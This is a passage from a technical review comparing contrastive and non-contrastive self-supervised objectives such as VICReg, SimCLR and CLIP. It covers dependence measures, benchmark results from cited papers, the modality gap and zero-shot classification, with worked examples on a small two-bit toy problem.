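| VICReg | 68.13% |
| VICReg-exp | 68.00% |
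| VICReg-ctr | 67.92% |
| SimCLR, original settings | 66.33% |
| SimCLR, tuned | 68.6% |

The tuned SimCLR used VICReg's projector, a temperature of 0.15 and a different learning rate. Garrido and colleagues also found that popular SimCLR implementations shrank the gradients when training ran on several processors, and that correcting this had a large effect. After 1,000 epochs, a SimCLR variant with VICReg's normalisation reached 72.6%, compared with 73.3% for VICReg. Garrido and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to limited tuning.

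The projector mattered more than the loss. Replacing a small projector with a large one added 3.5 to 4 points for VICReg and VICReg-ctr. VICReg also depended less on a wide embedding than its original paper suggested. With 256 coordinates, tuning raised its accuracy from 55.9% to 61.36%, and a larger projector raised it further to 65.01%.

These results show that the two families can reach similar accuracy on one benchmark. Because the classifier uses the layer below the projector, similar accuracy doesn't establish that the embeddings converge to the same optimum.

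### Features determined by the dependence alone

Another way to unify two losses is to show that they extract the same information, even if their formulas differ. In *Dependence Induced Representations*, Xu and Zheng call a learned feature dependence induced if it stays the same when we relabel X and Z or attach irrelevant randomness to either. They prove that, for variables with finitely many values, such features are always functions of the singular functions f_k and g_k, so the loss affects only which functions of them are learned.

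They also give a test for losses, which replaces a feature with its average over all inputs that relate to the other variable in the same way. If this replacement never raises the loss, some minimiser consists of dependence-induced features. If it always lowers the loss unless the feature was already constant over those inputs, every minimiser consists of such features. Cross-entropy and the hinge loss of support vector machines meet the first condition, and adding a small penalty on the size of the features is enough to meet the second.

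The spectral contrastive loss also passes, as does CLIP's large-batch loss if the embeddings may have any length up to a fixed maximum. The result does not directly cover CLIP's requirement that all embeddings have the same length, because averaging two different vectors of length 1 gives a shorter one. Two extra coordinates can restore the length, as in the earlier argument about CLIP's optimum.

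Another of their results shows why losses with different targets can learn equivalent features. Suppose the inner products of two encoders exactly equal a one-to-one function of r, and neither embedding has redundant coordinates. Then each embedding keeps all the information its input has about the other input, and as little else as possible. Any two embeddings of the same input that do this determine each other. CLIP targets log r and the spectral loss targets r, so with enough coordinates their features contain the same information. In the two-bit example, (x1, x2) and (x1, x2, x1 x2) determine each other.

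VICReg fails the test because of its variance term. Averaging can only reduce a feature's variance, which raises the penalty once the variance is below the target.

The effect is clearest when the inputs are independent. Suppose X and Z each consist of two fair bits, with no link between X and Z. Dependence-induced features must then be constant, and constant outputs of width 2 give a loss of 49.5 under VICReg's published equations. If each coordinate instead copies a different bit with standard deviation m, disagreement adds 25m² per coordinate in each branch, and the variance term adds 12.5(1 - m). The total is lowest at m = 0.25, where it is about 43.7. Under the pseudocode, the best standard deviation is 0.5 and the loss is 37.5.

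VICReg's loss is therefore lower for embeddings that carry unrelated variation than for constant ones. In real training, this would matter mainly when the encoders run out of shared features. As long as enough strongly correlated functions remain to fill the embedding, the cut-off in VICReg's wide-embedding solution excludes functions with no correlation.

### Matching an assumed distribution

Mikulasch and Zenke (2026), in *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning via Latent Distribution Matching*, derive both families from one objective that does not reward mutual information. They choose a model p(a, b) of how paired embeddings should be distributed and train the encoders to match it:

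    F = E_pair[ log p(a, b) ] + H(A, B)

This is the negative KL divergence from the actual distribution of pairs to the model, so its maximum is zero, reached when the two agree. The first term is higher when the pairs are likely under the model, and the joint entropy H(A, B) prevents collapse. Adding the mutual information I(A; B) replaces the joint entropy with H(A) + H(B) and gives a well-known lower bound on mutual information.

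Different assumptions then lead to different losses:

- For a relative of VICReg, the model lets A spread anywhere and places B around A with Gaussian noise. A log-determinant of the covariance matrix estimates the entropy.
- For SimCLR, the model spreads embeddings evenly over a sphere and places B near A. The similarities between examples estimate the entropy.

Both derivations start from the version with the mutual information added. Mikulasch and Zenke also trained the version without it, and compared the accuracy of linear classifiers:

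| Method | Mutual information term | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative of VICReg | Yes | 91.9% | 68.6% | 74.7% |
| Relative of VICReg | No | 92.1% | 69.5% | 75.9% |
| SimCLR | Yes | 91.4% | 66.0% | 73.1% |
| SimCLR | No | 90.9% | 64.8% | 72.1% |

The term helped one method slightly and hurt the other. The choice of space and entropy estimate had a clear effect, but across all their combinations they found no systematic difference from adding the term. They argue that this is because maximising entropy already pushes encoders to keep different inputs apart, at which point mutual information is at its maximum.

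In the two-bit example, rewarding mutual information changes the value of the VICReg relative's objective but not the best encoder. Suppose both branches share an encoder, the model's noise has variance 1, and a coordinate has variance v and correlation ρ with its partner. The agreement term is then -v(1 - ρ). The entropy term is log v with the mutual information included, and log v + ½ log(1 - ρ²) without it. Since ½ log(1 - ρ²) does not depend on v, the best variance is 1/(1 - ρ) either way. Both versions also rank features by correlation, so both keep the two bits, with variances of 10 and 2.

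This calculation uses the log-determinant, which VICReg's published penalties only approximate, so the framework explains a close relative of VICReg better than VICReg itself.

CLIP's mismatched similarities estimate entropy only under the further assumption that image and caption embeddings have the same distribution on the sphere. In SimCLR, these similarities compare embeddings from one encoder, so they estimate how crowded that encoder's output is. CLIP compares an image embedding with caption embeddings, which estimates how many captions lie near the image. Measurements of trained CLIP models placed image and caption embeddings on separate shells.

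Mikulasch and Zenke also prove that, under three conditions, matching recovers the variables that generated the data, up to an invertible linear map and a shift. The true variables must follow a Gaussian distribution around a prediction from their past, the encoder must not merge different inputs, and the predictions must cover the whole space of variables. In a simulated two-dimensional system that met the Gaussian condition, a linear readout of the learned embedding explained 94% of the variance in the true position. Pairs of cropped photographs, or photographs and captions, may not satisfy these conditions.

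### Comparing the losses on images and text

In the MS-COCO experiment, Bardes and colleagues encoded images with a ResNet-152 and captions with a small recurrent network, and gave each VICReg branch its own regularisation weight. The contrastive loss in the comparison came from VSE++, an earlier method that focuses on the hardest mismatched examples.

VICReg led in finding images for captions as well as captions for images. Given a caption, it ranked a correct image first in 45.2% of cases, compared with 42.9% for Barlow Twins and 41.3% for the VSE++ loss. A correct image appeared in the top ten in 84.2%, 83.5% and 81.2% of cases, respectively. The experiment does not include CLIP's InfoNCE loss and covers only one captioned dataset.

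A second experiment used only images, with a different network in each branch. With a ResNet-50 in one branch and a vision transformer in the other, VICReg reached 66.2% on ImageNet after 100 epochs, Barlow Twins 63.9% and SimCLR 63.5%. Using two separately trained ResNet-50s instead of shared weights lowered accuracy most for Barlow Twins, which penalises cross-correlations. It lost 4.5 points, compared with 2.1 for VICReg and 1.3 for SimCLR. SimCLR's lower scores are less informative because its shared-weight baseline was 64.4%, four points below what Garrido and colleagues later obtained by tuning SimCLR.

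## Does stronger dependence give better representations?

If CLIP and VICReg work because they maximise dependence, then among encoders trained on the same pairs, those that score higher on a dependence measure should produce more useful embeddings. Pairs that share more information should also train better encoders. Experiments support the first prediction only for certain measures and contradict the second.

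### Equal mutual information, unequal accuracy

Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019), in *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning*, split images of handwritten digits (MNIST) into halves X and Z and trained invertible networks to raise a lower bound on the mutual information between the embeddings A and B. Invertible encoders lose no information, so I(A; B) equalled I(X; Z) throughout training. Even so, a linear classifier that predicted the digit from the embedding became more accurate as training went on. They also found invertible encoders whose embeddings gave the classifier lower accuracy than the roughly 85% it reached on raw pixels.

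The bound changed during training even though the mutual information was fixed. Training could improve the bound only by reducing the penalty for dependence that the score cannot express, so the gain in accuracy came from the form of the embedding. The experiment is equally strong evidence against the mean square contingency as an explanation, since invertible encoders also leave it unchanged. It does not rule out linear canonical correlations or HSIC, because an invertible encoder can change them.

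Scoring the pairs with a small neural network that takes both embeddings as input gave tighter bounds than simpler scores, but worse features. The two-bit example suggests why. The mismatched codes (x1, x1 x2) and (z2, z1 z2) hold all 0.625 nats of the dependence, but the best inner-product score extracts only 0.051 nats. A flexible score could extract all of it, so training with one does not push the encoders to store the bits in a simple form.

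In a third experiment, Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues trained different kinds of encoder to reach the same value of the bound. Convolutional networks, which apply the same filters at every position in an image, gave better features than fully connected ones. They concluded that mutual information alone cannot explain why these methods work, and that their success depends heavily on the architecture and the score. Halves of digit images are very different from CLIP's data, but the argument about invertible encoders holds for any dataset.

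### Five objectives on the same network

In 2025, Ryu and colleagues compared five dependence objectives by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with each, using the same optimiser and a batch size of 256, and then fitting a linear classifier. All five objectives estimate the density ratio r, and the best value of each measures dependence between the views. The objectives differ in how they penalise errors in the estimate.

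| Objective | Accuracy | True class in top five |
|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE | 65.98% | 89.69% |
| InfoNCE with anchor | 65.74% | 89.24% |
| Chi-squared | 65.59% | 88.4% |
| Jensen-Shannon | 61.69% | 87.33% |
| Spherical | 4.33% | 17.91% |

The anchor, the extra class that made InfoNCE's estimates of mutual information more accurate, didn't improve the features. The 0.24-point difference is too small to conclude that the anchor hurt them. Ryu and colleagues infer that the free factor in plain InfoNCE is either nearly constant or irrelevant to the features.

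Like the spectral contrastive loss, the chi-squared objective fits the similarity score to r by least squares, so its best value measures the mean square contingency. It scored within 0.4 points of InfoNCE, which is consistent with the small gap between InfoNCE and SSL-HSIC with a linear kernel.

The Jensen-Shannon objective classifies single pairs as true or mismatched, with equal total weight on each kind. Its ideal score is log r, which is also an ideal score for InfoNCE, but it lost more than four points of accuracy. The spherical objective divides the probability given to the right answer by the Euclidean norm of the vector of all the probabilities. Its optimum also recovers r exactly, but its accuracy was close to the 1% expected from guessing. Ryu and colleagues attribute this failure to poor optimisation, and the Jensen-Shannon result to the lack of many competing candidates.

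Objectives with the same ideal solution can therefore train very different encoders. The experiment covers only one small network and one dataset, but it is enough to show that training with a valid dependence measure does not guarantee good features.

### Maximising a dependence measure openly

Hu, Bu and Príncipe (2023), in *Feature Learning in Image Hierarchies using Functional Maximal Correlation*, trained encoders on an explicit measure of dependence. For centred embeddings, their method, HFMCA, minimises

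    D = log det J - log det S_AA - log det S_BB = Σ_k log(1 - ρ_k²)

where J is the covariance matrix of A and B stacked into one vector, and the ρ_k are the linear canonical correlations between them. Strong correlations make D very negative. In the two-bit example, copying both bits gives log 0.19 + log 0.75 = -1.95, and repeating the first bit gives only -1.66. Rescaling the embeddings changes nothing. D therefore avoids both weaknesses of linear HSIC, which rewards large and redundant embeddings.

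If A and B are jointly Gaussian, -D/2 is their mutual information. For the two bits, -D/2 is 0.97 nats, more than their true mutual information of 0.625 nats, so D measures dependence but not, in general, mutual information. A companion paper, *Learning Orthonormal Features in Self-Supervised Learning using Functional Maximal Correlation*, interprets the learned features as basis functions of the density ratio, which are the singular functions described earlier.

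Hu and colleagues do not pair two altered copies of an image. They make nine copies and maximise the dependence between a single copy and the whole set, which a second small network condenses into one vector. They trained a ResNet-18 with batches of 64 and classified each test image by its nearest neighbours among the embedded training images. The results on CIFAR-100 were:

| Method | Copies per image | 20 epochs | 200 epochs | 800 epochs |
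|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 2 | 19.6% | 43.9% | 65.7% |
| VICReg | 2 | 20.3% | 37.8% | 68.5% |
| Barlow Twins | 2 | 28.1% | 47.1% | 70.9% |
| FastSiam | more than 2 | 45.8% | 62.2% | 69.9% |
| HFMCA | 9 | 47.5% | 67.6% | 70.3% |

HFMCA learned much faster per epoch, but each of its epochs processes 4.5 times as many images as a two-copy method's. FastSiam, which also uses several copies, shows most of the same early advantage without this dependence measure. By 800 epochs the two-copy methods had nearly caught up with HFMCA, and Barlow Twins was slightly ahead. Hu and colleagues also tried maximising dependence between neighbouring layers, but this extra term lowered accuracy after 800 epochs from 70.3% to 67.9%.

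Huang (2026), in *Gaussian Joint Embeddings For Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, turned to an HSIC objective because a likelihood objective had failed. He models A and B as jointly Gaussian and tries to maximise the likelihood of the pairs. If the covariance matrix J is estimated from the same batch as the embeddings, the term that compares the data with the model is constant. The loss then depends only on ½ log det J, which shrinking the embeddings lowers without limit. Huang's first remedy is to reverse the sign and maximise log det J.

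This prevents collapse, but it also reverses the reward for dependence, because log det J = log det S_AA + log det S_BB + D. With one coordinate per branch, pairing x1 with z1 gives log 0.19 = -1.66, while pairing x1 with the unrelated bit z2 gives 0, so the reversed loss favours two independent embeddings.

Huang's alternative, maximising HSIC between the branches, restores the reward. He argues that it also resists collapse, because a constant encoder has an HSIC of zero, but this rules out only full collapse, not dimensional collapse. If the two-bit embeddings have length 1 and HSIC uses a Gaussian kernel of width 1, copying both bits gives an HSIC of about 0.05, while repeating the first bit gives about 0.15. Li and colleagues avoid this preference for the repeated bit in SSL-HSIC by subtracting a penalty on HSIC(A, A). Huang mentions that his objective could be combined with a log-determinant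 penalty on each branch, and such a penalty would exclude the repeated bit.

### Less dependence between the views can help

Those comparisons kept the pairs fixed, but in *What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?*, Tian, Sun and colleagues (2020) varied them. They argue that two views should share exactly the information a later task needs. If the views share less, the encoder misses something useful, and if they share more, it also learns irrelevant detail. Accuracy should therefore peak at an intermediate amount of shared information.

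To test this, they cut two 64-by-64-pixel patches from the same photograph, at offsets increasing from 64 to 384 pixels. The InfoNCE estimate of mutual information fell as the distance grew. Classification accuracy on two other image datasets rose and then fell, peaking at an offset of 128 pixels. Accuracy followed the same pattern when they varied the strength of cropping and recolouring on ImageNet. A stronger mix of alterations reached 70.1% on ImageNet after 200 epochs and 73.0% after 800. MoCo v2, an earlier contrastive method, reached 67.5% after 200.

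The estimate of mutual information depends on the network, so Tian and colleagues changed only the views within each comparison. But stronger cropping also changes how the training images look, so the curves do not show the effect of mutual information alone.

Hu and colleagues found a similar pattern with their own measure, for which a value closer to zero means weaker dependence:

| Crop strength | Dependence cost D | Accuracy |
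|---|---|---|
| 0 (no cropping) | -30.4 | 24.8% |
| 0.25 | -26.1 | 54.5% |
| 0.5 | -25.4 | 67.7% |
| 0.75 | -21.9 | 71.2% |
| 1 | -15.1 | 69.9% |

They suggest that measured dependence could show how good a set of augmentations is without a classification test. Their other results make this doubtful. Training without greyscale conversion gave a loss of -18.1 and 61.2% accuracy, while mild colour changes gave a loss of -18.8, meaning stronger dependence, and 69.6% accuracy.

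Hu and colleagues also observe that some dependence remains under the harshest alterations, and attribute it to the dataset. It could also come from their design, because the set of nine copies contains the single copy, so the two would be dependent even if the nine copies were unrelated images. In that case every feature would have a correlation of 1/3 with its own average over the set. With 128 features, the loss would be 128 × log(8/9), or about -15.1, which is the value they measured at full crop strength. Accuracy there was still 69.9%, so the copies clearly did share information, and the networks probably did not reach the lowest achievable loss.

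This is consistent with a loss that maximises dependence between A and B. Designers choose how much X and Z share, and training then keeps as much of it as the loss and the network allow. In the two-bit example, reducing what is shared can help if the later task is to predict x2. VICReg's best two-coordinate embedding repeats the first bit, so a classifier can only guess x2. Scrambling z1 lowers the mutual information between the views from 0.902 to 0.189 bits, but VICReg's best embedding then repeats the second bit, and the classifier is always right.

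### When the views share the wrong thing

Tian and colleagues created this situation with videos of a handwritten digit moving over a fixed photograph. One view was a sequence of frames and the other was a single later frame. They controlled which of three factors (digit, position and background) matched between the views and chose the others at random. After contrastive training, they trained a classifier or a position predictor on the frozen encoder's output. Guessing would give an error of about 90% for digits and for backgrounds.

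| What the views share | Digit error | Background error | Position error (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | 16.8% | 88.6% | 13.6 |
| Background | 88.6% | 51.7% | 16.1 |
| Position | 57.9% | 87.6% | 3.95 |
| Digit and position | 14.5% | 88.9% | 13.7 |
| Digit and background | 88.2% | 53.9% | 16.3 |
| All three | 88.8% | 56.3% | 16.2 |
| (Training with labels) | 3.4% | 45.3% | 0.93 |

When the two views shared the background as well as the digit, the digit error rose from 16.8% to 88.2%, even though the total dependence had increased. Tian and colleagues suggest that the background carries more bits and becomes a shortcut. The limit on InfoNCE makes this plausible. If nearly every example in a batch has a different background, matching backgrounds is enough to find the true partner, and recognising the digit can hardly lower the loss.

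A dependence objective does not measure relevance to the task, so training favours whichever shared features are strongest and easiest to learn. The representation can therefore miss what the task needs even when both views contain it.

### What only one view contains

A dependence objective also gives no reward for information that one view holds alone. Liang, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Factorized Contrastive Learning*, divide the information that X and Z hold about a task Y into three parts:

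    I(X, Z; Y) = I(X; Z; Y) + I(X; Y | Z) + I(Z; Y | X)

The first term on the right, the shared part, equals I(X; Z) - I(X; Z | Y), which is the information the views share minus what they would still share if Y were known. The other two terms are what each view adds to the other. Liang and colleagues call the assumption that both are close to zero multi-view redundancy. The assumption is reasonable for photographs and literal captions, but they name cases where it fails, such as medical sensors, a robot's force sensors, and cartoons with figurative captions.

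If the assumption fails, they prove, the best contrastive embeddings retain only the shared part. The proof also assumes that the embedding of X contains nothing about Y beyond what Z reveals, which is false in the two-bit example. If the task there is to predict x1, the shared part is 0.714 bits and X adds 0.286, but an encoder that maximises dependence must copy x1, so it keeps the full bit. The theorem describes cases where the private information is separate from the shared information. If X had a third bit unrelated to Z, the encoder could drop it without reducing dependence, and the embedding would then fail on a task that needed that bit.

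Dufumier, Castillo Navarro and colleagues (2024), in *What to Align in Multimodal Contrastive Learning?*, divide information more finely into redundant information, available from either view; unique information, available from only one; and synergistic information, which appears only when both views are present. They state as a lemma that cross-modal contrastive learning captures only redundant information if multi-view redundancy holds. But that assumption makes the unique and synergistic parts almost zero, so the lemma doesn't show that contrastive learning misses much. It also doesn't cover the important case, where the assumption fails.

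Synergistic information can be preserved even then. Suppose the task is to decide whether x1 and z1 agree. Neither bit alone helps, but together they determine the answer. Encoders that copy both bits retain everything needed, although a linear classifier cannot compute the answer because it depends on the product x1 z1. *UrbanFusion* (2025), which learns representations of places, repeats the general claim that contrastive alignment neglects unique and synergistic content. The two-bit cases show that whether this happens depends on how the shared and private parts are mixed.

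Researchers have proposed several remedies:

- Liang and colleagues train separate embeddings for shared and unique information. They maximise lower bounds on the information they want to keep and minimise upper bounds on the rest. On synthetic data, their method kept its accuracy as the share of unique information rose, while SimCLR's fell.
- Dufumier and colleagues feed both views into one network, which produces a single fused embedding. Training maximises agreement between the embeddings of two altered copies of the same pair, and between these and the embeddings of each view alone.
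- Wang (2022), in *Rethinking Minimal Sufficient Representation in Contrastive Learning*, rewards the embedding for keeping more information about its own input, and reports significant gains for several contrastive methods on later tasks.

The upper bound on mutual information from Liang and colleagues is loose when dependence is strong. It is the average score of true pairs minus the average score of independent pairs. In the two-bit example, it gives 1.60 nats, while the true mutual information is 0.625 nats. Using the bound to subtract shared information would therefore remove too much.

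Dufumier and colleagues tested their method on pairs of synthetic images with ten possible shapes, textures and colours. The images in a pair had the same shape, which made shape redundant information, and each had its own texture, which was unique information. A third task combined texture and colour and required both images. Using linear classifiers, they found that only their method captured all three kinds of information.

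These remedies still maximise dependence. Dufumier and colleagues use InfoNCE, but apply it to two altered copies of a whole image-text pair instead of to an image and its text. If a caption mentions only the dog, whether the encoder keeps information about the background now depends on the alterations rather than on the caption.

### Choosing views so that what they share matters

Defenders of the dependence account can reply that researchers don't choose pairs arbitrarily. Tian and colleagues point out that researchers usually use domain knowledge to construct views that change the input while preserving what matters. For example, a photograph of a dog still shows a dog after it is cropped and recoloured. Captions work similarly. Dufumier and colleagues describe image-text training as a clever way to supervise an image encoder, which explains why it transfers so well to classification.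 *Poly-View Contrastive Learning* (2024) states the underlying assumption that each pair of views in two-view methods shares the information of interest. It proposes using more views, which together may contain more of that information.

The reply explains well why maximising dependence works on standard benchmarks, and it implies that much of the success comes from the pairs. When Hu and colleagues changed only the strength of cropping, accuracy ranged from 24.8% to 71.2%. Ryu and colleagues' three best objectives differed by only 0.4 points.

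It also assumes that the designer knows the later task. Recolouring helps an encoder recognise objects but discards the information needed to tell a yellow flower from a red one. Dufumier and colleagues raise this example against Liang and colleagues, whose method needs alterations that preserve exactly the task-relevant information. Their own method makes a similar assumption. They defend recolouring the flower because the model can then focus on its shape, but that doesn't help if the task depends on colour.

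Tian and colleagues tried to learn good views automatically. They trained a network to transform the colours of each image and split the result into two views that shared as little information as possible, while training encoders to maximise that information. They then trained new encoders on these views and classified images from STL-10, a set of 100,000 unlabelled and 5,000 labelled photographs. The views learned from ordinary red, green and blue channels gave 82.4% accuracy, compared with 81.5% for the raw channels. Results varied widely between runs, and the views usually shared too little information.

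Using the 5,000 labels to make each view also predictive of the class raised accuracy to 86.0%. Using the labels without reducing the shared information gave only 79.9%. In a colour format that already separates brightness from colour, the raw channels gave 86.6% and the views learned with labels gave 87.0%.

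## What does dependence leave undecided when the embeddings are used?

Most of the accuracies reported so far come from a linear classifier trained on one branch. Such a classifier can undo any rotation of the embedding, so its accuracy does not depend on how A and B are rotated relative to each other. CLIP's users train no classifier and instead compare image embeddings with caption embeddings by cosine similarity, which works only if both branches use the same coordinate system.

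### Rotating one branch

In the two-bit example, let both encoders copy their bits, and then rotate B while leaving A alone. This leaves mutual information, canonical correlations and linear HSIC unchanged, but it can ruin retrieval:

| Rotation of B | Mutual information (bits) | Average a·b over true pairs | Probability that a true caption outranks a random one | VICReg loss, equations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
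| None | 0.902 | 1.4 | 0.7625 | 30 |
| 90 degrees | 0.902 | 0 | 0.5 | 100 |
| 180 degrees | 0.902 | -1.4 | 0.2375 | 170 |

Rotating B by 90 degrees gives (-z2, z1), so the inner product pairs x1 with z2 and x2 with z1, which are unrelated. Search by cosine similarity is then no better than chance, although A and B are as dependent as before. Matched pairs would be enough to correct this, because the singular value decomposition of S_AB gives the rotation that maximises the average inner product.

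CLIP avoids the problem because its score is an inner product. With equally weighted unit vectors and a logit scale of 1.73, the large-batch loss is 0.54 nats below log N. Rotating B by 90 degrees removes the reward for matched pairs and leaves the penalty unchanged, so the loss rises to 0.67 nats above log N. VICReg avoids the problem through its squared distance, which compares each coordinate of A with the same coordinate of B.

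The log-determinant cost of Hu and colleagues has no such term. It depends only on the canonical correlations, so it has the same value at all three rotations. Encoders trained on it could support a linear classifier but not search by cosine similarity.

CLIP fixes only the relative orientation of its branches: rotating both embeddings together, as Gupta and colleagues note, changes none of its scores.

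### The modality gap

CLIP's loss also leaves partly undecided where the image embeddings lie relative to the text embeddings. In 2022, Victor Weixin Liang, Yuhui Zhang and colleagues reported that the two sets occupy separate regions of the sphere, even though CLIP matches pairs well, and called this the modality gap. They traced it to random initialisation, which confines each network's outputs to a narrow cone, and argued that contrastive training preserves the separation.

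The two-bit example shows how a gap can coexist with a perfect loss. CLIP's optimal embeddings there have two coordinates and need a logit scale of 2.02. Shrink both coordinates by a factor of 0.8 and add a constant third one:

    a = (0.682 x1, 0.417 x2,  0.6)
    b = (0.682 z1, 0.417 z2, -0.6)
    k = 3.16

The vectors still have length 1. Every image-caption cosine has been multiplied by 0.64 and then lowered by 0.36. The larger logit scale cancels the multiplication, and the subtraction cancels inside the loss because it is the same for every pair. The loss, the rankings and the mutual information are unchanged, but the average image and caption embeddings are now 1.2 apart on a sphere of diameter 2.

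VICReg's loss would penalise this gap, because its agreement term includes the squared distance between the two means.

### What causes the gap?

Yi, Douady and Chen (2025), in *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, argue that the loss tends to close the modality gap. They prove that if the encoders can place embeddings anywhere on the sphere, the loss is lowest when each image's embedding coincides with its caption's and the pairs are spread evenly. They also prove that the gap closes if each modality must stay in a cone that spans all dimensions. If the embeddings collapse into two different hyperplanes, a gap remains and equals the smallest angle between the hyperplanes. They conclude that dimensional collapse causes the gap.

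The proof does not fully support this conclusion. The theorem assumes the smallest angle, so it shows that the gap shrinks as far as the encoders allow, but not why they cannot shrink it further. The unconstrained result also assumes a fixed temperature and lets every image coincide with a caption of its own. In the two-bit example, captions are ambiguous, and a gap can exist without increasing the loss.

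Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, reply that dimensional collapse is neither necessary nor sufficient. They ran gradient descent on points that started in two tight clusters with equal variance in every direction, and it ended with almost zero loss and a gap. Their explanation has two stages:

1. While the clusters are small and far apart, the gradient mainly shrinks each cluster's spread along the line between them.
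2. Once neither cluster varies along that line, the attraction of the true partner and the repulsion of the others cancel in that direction. This step requires each point's matching probabilities to add up to 1 in both directions, from images to captions and from captions to images. Training then aligns the pairs in all the other directions and leaves the gap as it is.

The end state has the same form as the constant third coordinate above. Both the explanation and the theorems of Yi and colleagues can be correct, because the explanation is about where training goes and the theorems are about the minimum of the loss.

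But an initial separation is not necessary for a modality gap either. In *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026) gave two altered copies of the same handwritten digit to two separate encoders with identical starting weights. The embeddings overlapped at first but separated immediately at a temperature of 0.01. This happened only at low temperatures.

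Mager and colleagues suggest that moving the two modalities apart is an easy way to lower the similarity of mismatched pairs. This cannot be the whole explanation, because a uniform shift lowers the similarity of matched pairs equally and so cancels in the loss. The two-bit example suggests that temperature also matters because a low value can favour embeddings with large constant parts. At a fixed logit scale of 100, the scores would be far too extreme for such ambiguous captions. Encoders can correct this by making 98% of each vector's squared length constant, which brings the effective scale back to 2.02. The loss is the same whether the constant parts of the two branches coincide, are perpendicular or point in opposite directions, so their arrangement must depend on the path of training.

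Their remedy is to draw some mismatched examples from the same modality as the item being matched. Two images share the same constant part, so a gap between modalities makes them more similar to each other than either is to its caption, and this now raises the loss. Fine-tuning CLIP on MS-COCO this way shrank the gap, kept retrieval as good as with the standard loss, and improved zero-shot classification on all four datasets tested.

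### Whether closing the gap helps

If every caption had exactly the same coordinate along the gap, subtracting the gap from the image embeddings would change all of an image's scores by the same amount and leave every prediction as it was. Measured models do not behave like this. Yi and colleagues reduced the gap in a trained CLIP model in three ways and measured zero-shot accuracy:

| Treatment | CIFAR-10 gap | CIFAR-10 accuracy | ImageNet gap | ImageNet accuracy |
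|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.7° | 89.00% | 71.0° | 63.34% |
| Shift by the average difference | 7.0° | 80.97% | 51.7° | 60.37% |
| Remove the dimensions that separate the modalities most | 72.5° | 14.91% | 69.7° | 49.50% |
| Project onto the directions both modalities use | 5.4° | 86.43% | 50.4° | 62.45% |

Even the best treatment loses a little accuracy, but Chowers and colleagues report no loss when they move one modality towards the mean of the other. They also prove that a smaller gap makes predictions less likely to change when the embeddings are perturbed, provided the gap is orthogonal to the variation within each modality. In the three-coordinate code, the same amount of noise can also reverse more rankings, because the constant coordinates that hold the gap shrink every difference between cosines to 64% of its size in the two-coordinate code.

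Sharma and Saxena (2026), in *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, explain much of the disagreement. Across 23 combinations of encoder and dataset, a single direction accounted for 94.4% to 99.9% of the squared distance between the image and text means. Captions have different coordinates along this direction, so subtracting the average image coordinate adds a different bias to each class. In their tests, that subtraction changed 27% of zero-shot predictions and lowered average accuracy from 60.71% to 58.65%. Subtracting the full mean of each modality instead raised accuracy by 2.47 points.

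The gap clearly harms search when images and captions share one index. In the three-coordinate code, a caption has a cosine of 0.28 with an image that matches it on both bits, but 0.65 with another caption that matches it only on the first. A search by caption therefore ranks captions that match partly above images that match fully. Centring each modality raised the quality of such mixed rankings by 0.169 on a scale from 0 to 1, but lowered recall in ordinary image-to-text and text-to-image search by 0.014.

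The size of the gap is also a poor guide to model quality. *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) reports that the gap mostly shrinks as either encoder grows, but zero-shot accuracy does not improve steadily.

### From image to caption to label

Even perfectly aligned embeddings only relate images to captions, while a classification task asks for a label Y. Mehta and Harchaoui describe zero-shot classification as a prediction in two stages. Let t(Y) be the number to predict, for example 1 if the image shows a dog and 0 otherwise. Someone with labelled images could learn the direct predictor. Zero-shot classification aims at the indirect predictor instead:

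    direct(x)   = E[ t(Y) | X = x ]
    indirect(x) = E[ g(Z) | X = x ],   where g(z) = E[ t(Y) | Z = z ]

Training on image-caption pairs supplies the link from X to Z, and prompts, which are captions written for each class, supply the link from Z to Y. The conversion rule turns the indirect predictor into an average of g(Z) r(x, Z) over captions drawn independently of the image, where r is the density ratio. If the classes are equally common and the prompts resemble the training captions, the predicted class is the one whose prompts have the highest average density ratio with the image.

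Replacing r with the first d terms of its expansion gives a similarity score between the image and the prompts:

    Σ_k σ_k f_k(x) g_k(z)

CLIP's rule has the same form but no weights σ_k, and the weights can matter. Suppose an image has bits (1, 1) and the only two prompts are (1, -1) and (-1, 1). An unweighted inner product of the copied bits gives both prompts a score of 0. The weighted one gives the first prompt 0.4 and the second -0.4, and the first is over six times as likely to accompany the image. Encoders can build in the weights by scaling their coordinates, and CLIP's optimal embeddings in the two-bit example do this by giving the strong bit the larger coordinate.

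A second difference remains, because CLIP's scores approximate log r and its users average them over the prompts of a class. Suppose the label is whether a caption's two bits agree, and each class has two prompts. For an image with bits (1, 1), the averages are:

| Class | Prompts | Average of r | Average of log r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bits agree | (1, 1) and (-1, -1) | 1.45 | -0.97 |
| Bits differ | (1, -1) and (-1, 1) | 0.55 | -0.97 |

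The indirect predictor chooses the first class and is right 72.5% of the time. CLIP's rule produces a tie, even with encoders that minimise its loss exactly. Averaging the exponentials of the scores would break the tie correctly. The problem arises when the prompts of one class differ greatly, so it should be small for templates that change only a few words.

### How far the indirect predictor can be from the direct one

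Theorem 1 of Mehta and Harchaoui bounds the squared difference between the two predictors. It assumes that test images would have the same distribution of captions as similar images did in training. The proof compares the predictors caption by caption:

1. The direct predictor is an average, over the captions that image x could have, of E[ t(Y) | x, z ], the best guess from image and caption together.
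2. The indirect predictor is an average over the same captions of the guess that the prompts imply from the caption alone.
3. The difference splits into two parts. One is the error in the prompts' guess from the caption, and the other is what the image adds to the best such guess.
4. Squaring the sum, and bounding the second part by a dependence measure, gives

    E[ (indirect - direct)² ] ≤ 2 (prompt bias) + 2 t_max² (residual dependence)

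Here t_max is the largest absolute value of t. Prompt bias is the average squared difference between the guess implied by the prompts and the best guess from the caption. Residual dependence is the mean square contingency between image and label given the caption, averaged over captions. It is zero when the image adds no information about the label beyond what is in the caption.

The bound identifies the right conditions for the two predictors to agree, but it can be loose. Give the images of the two-bit example a third bit, x3, which is unrelated to the captions. Let the label be one of the bits, scored +1 or -1, and let the prompts be unbiased:

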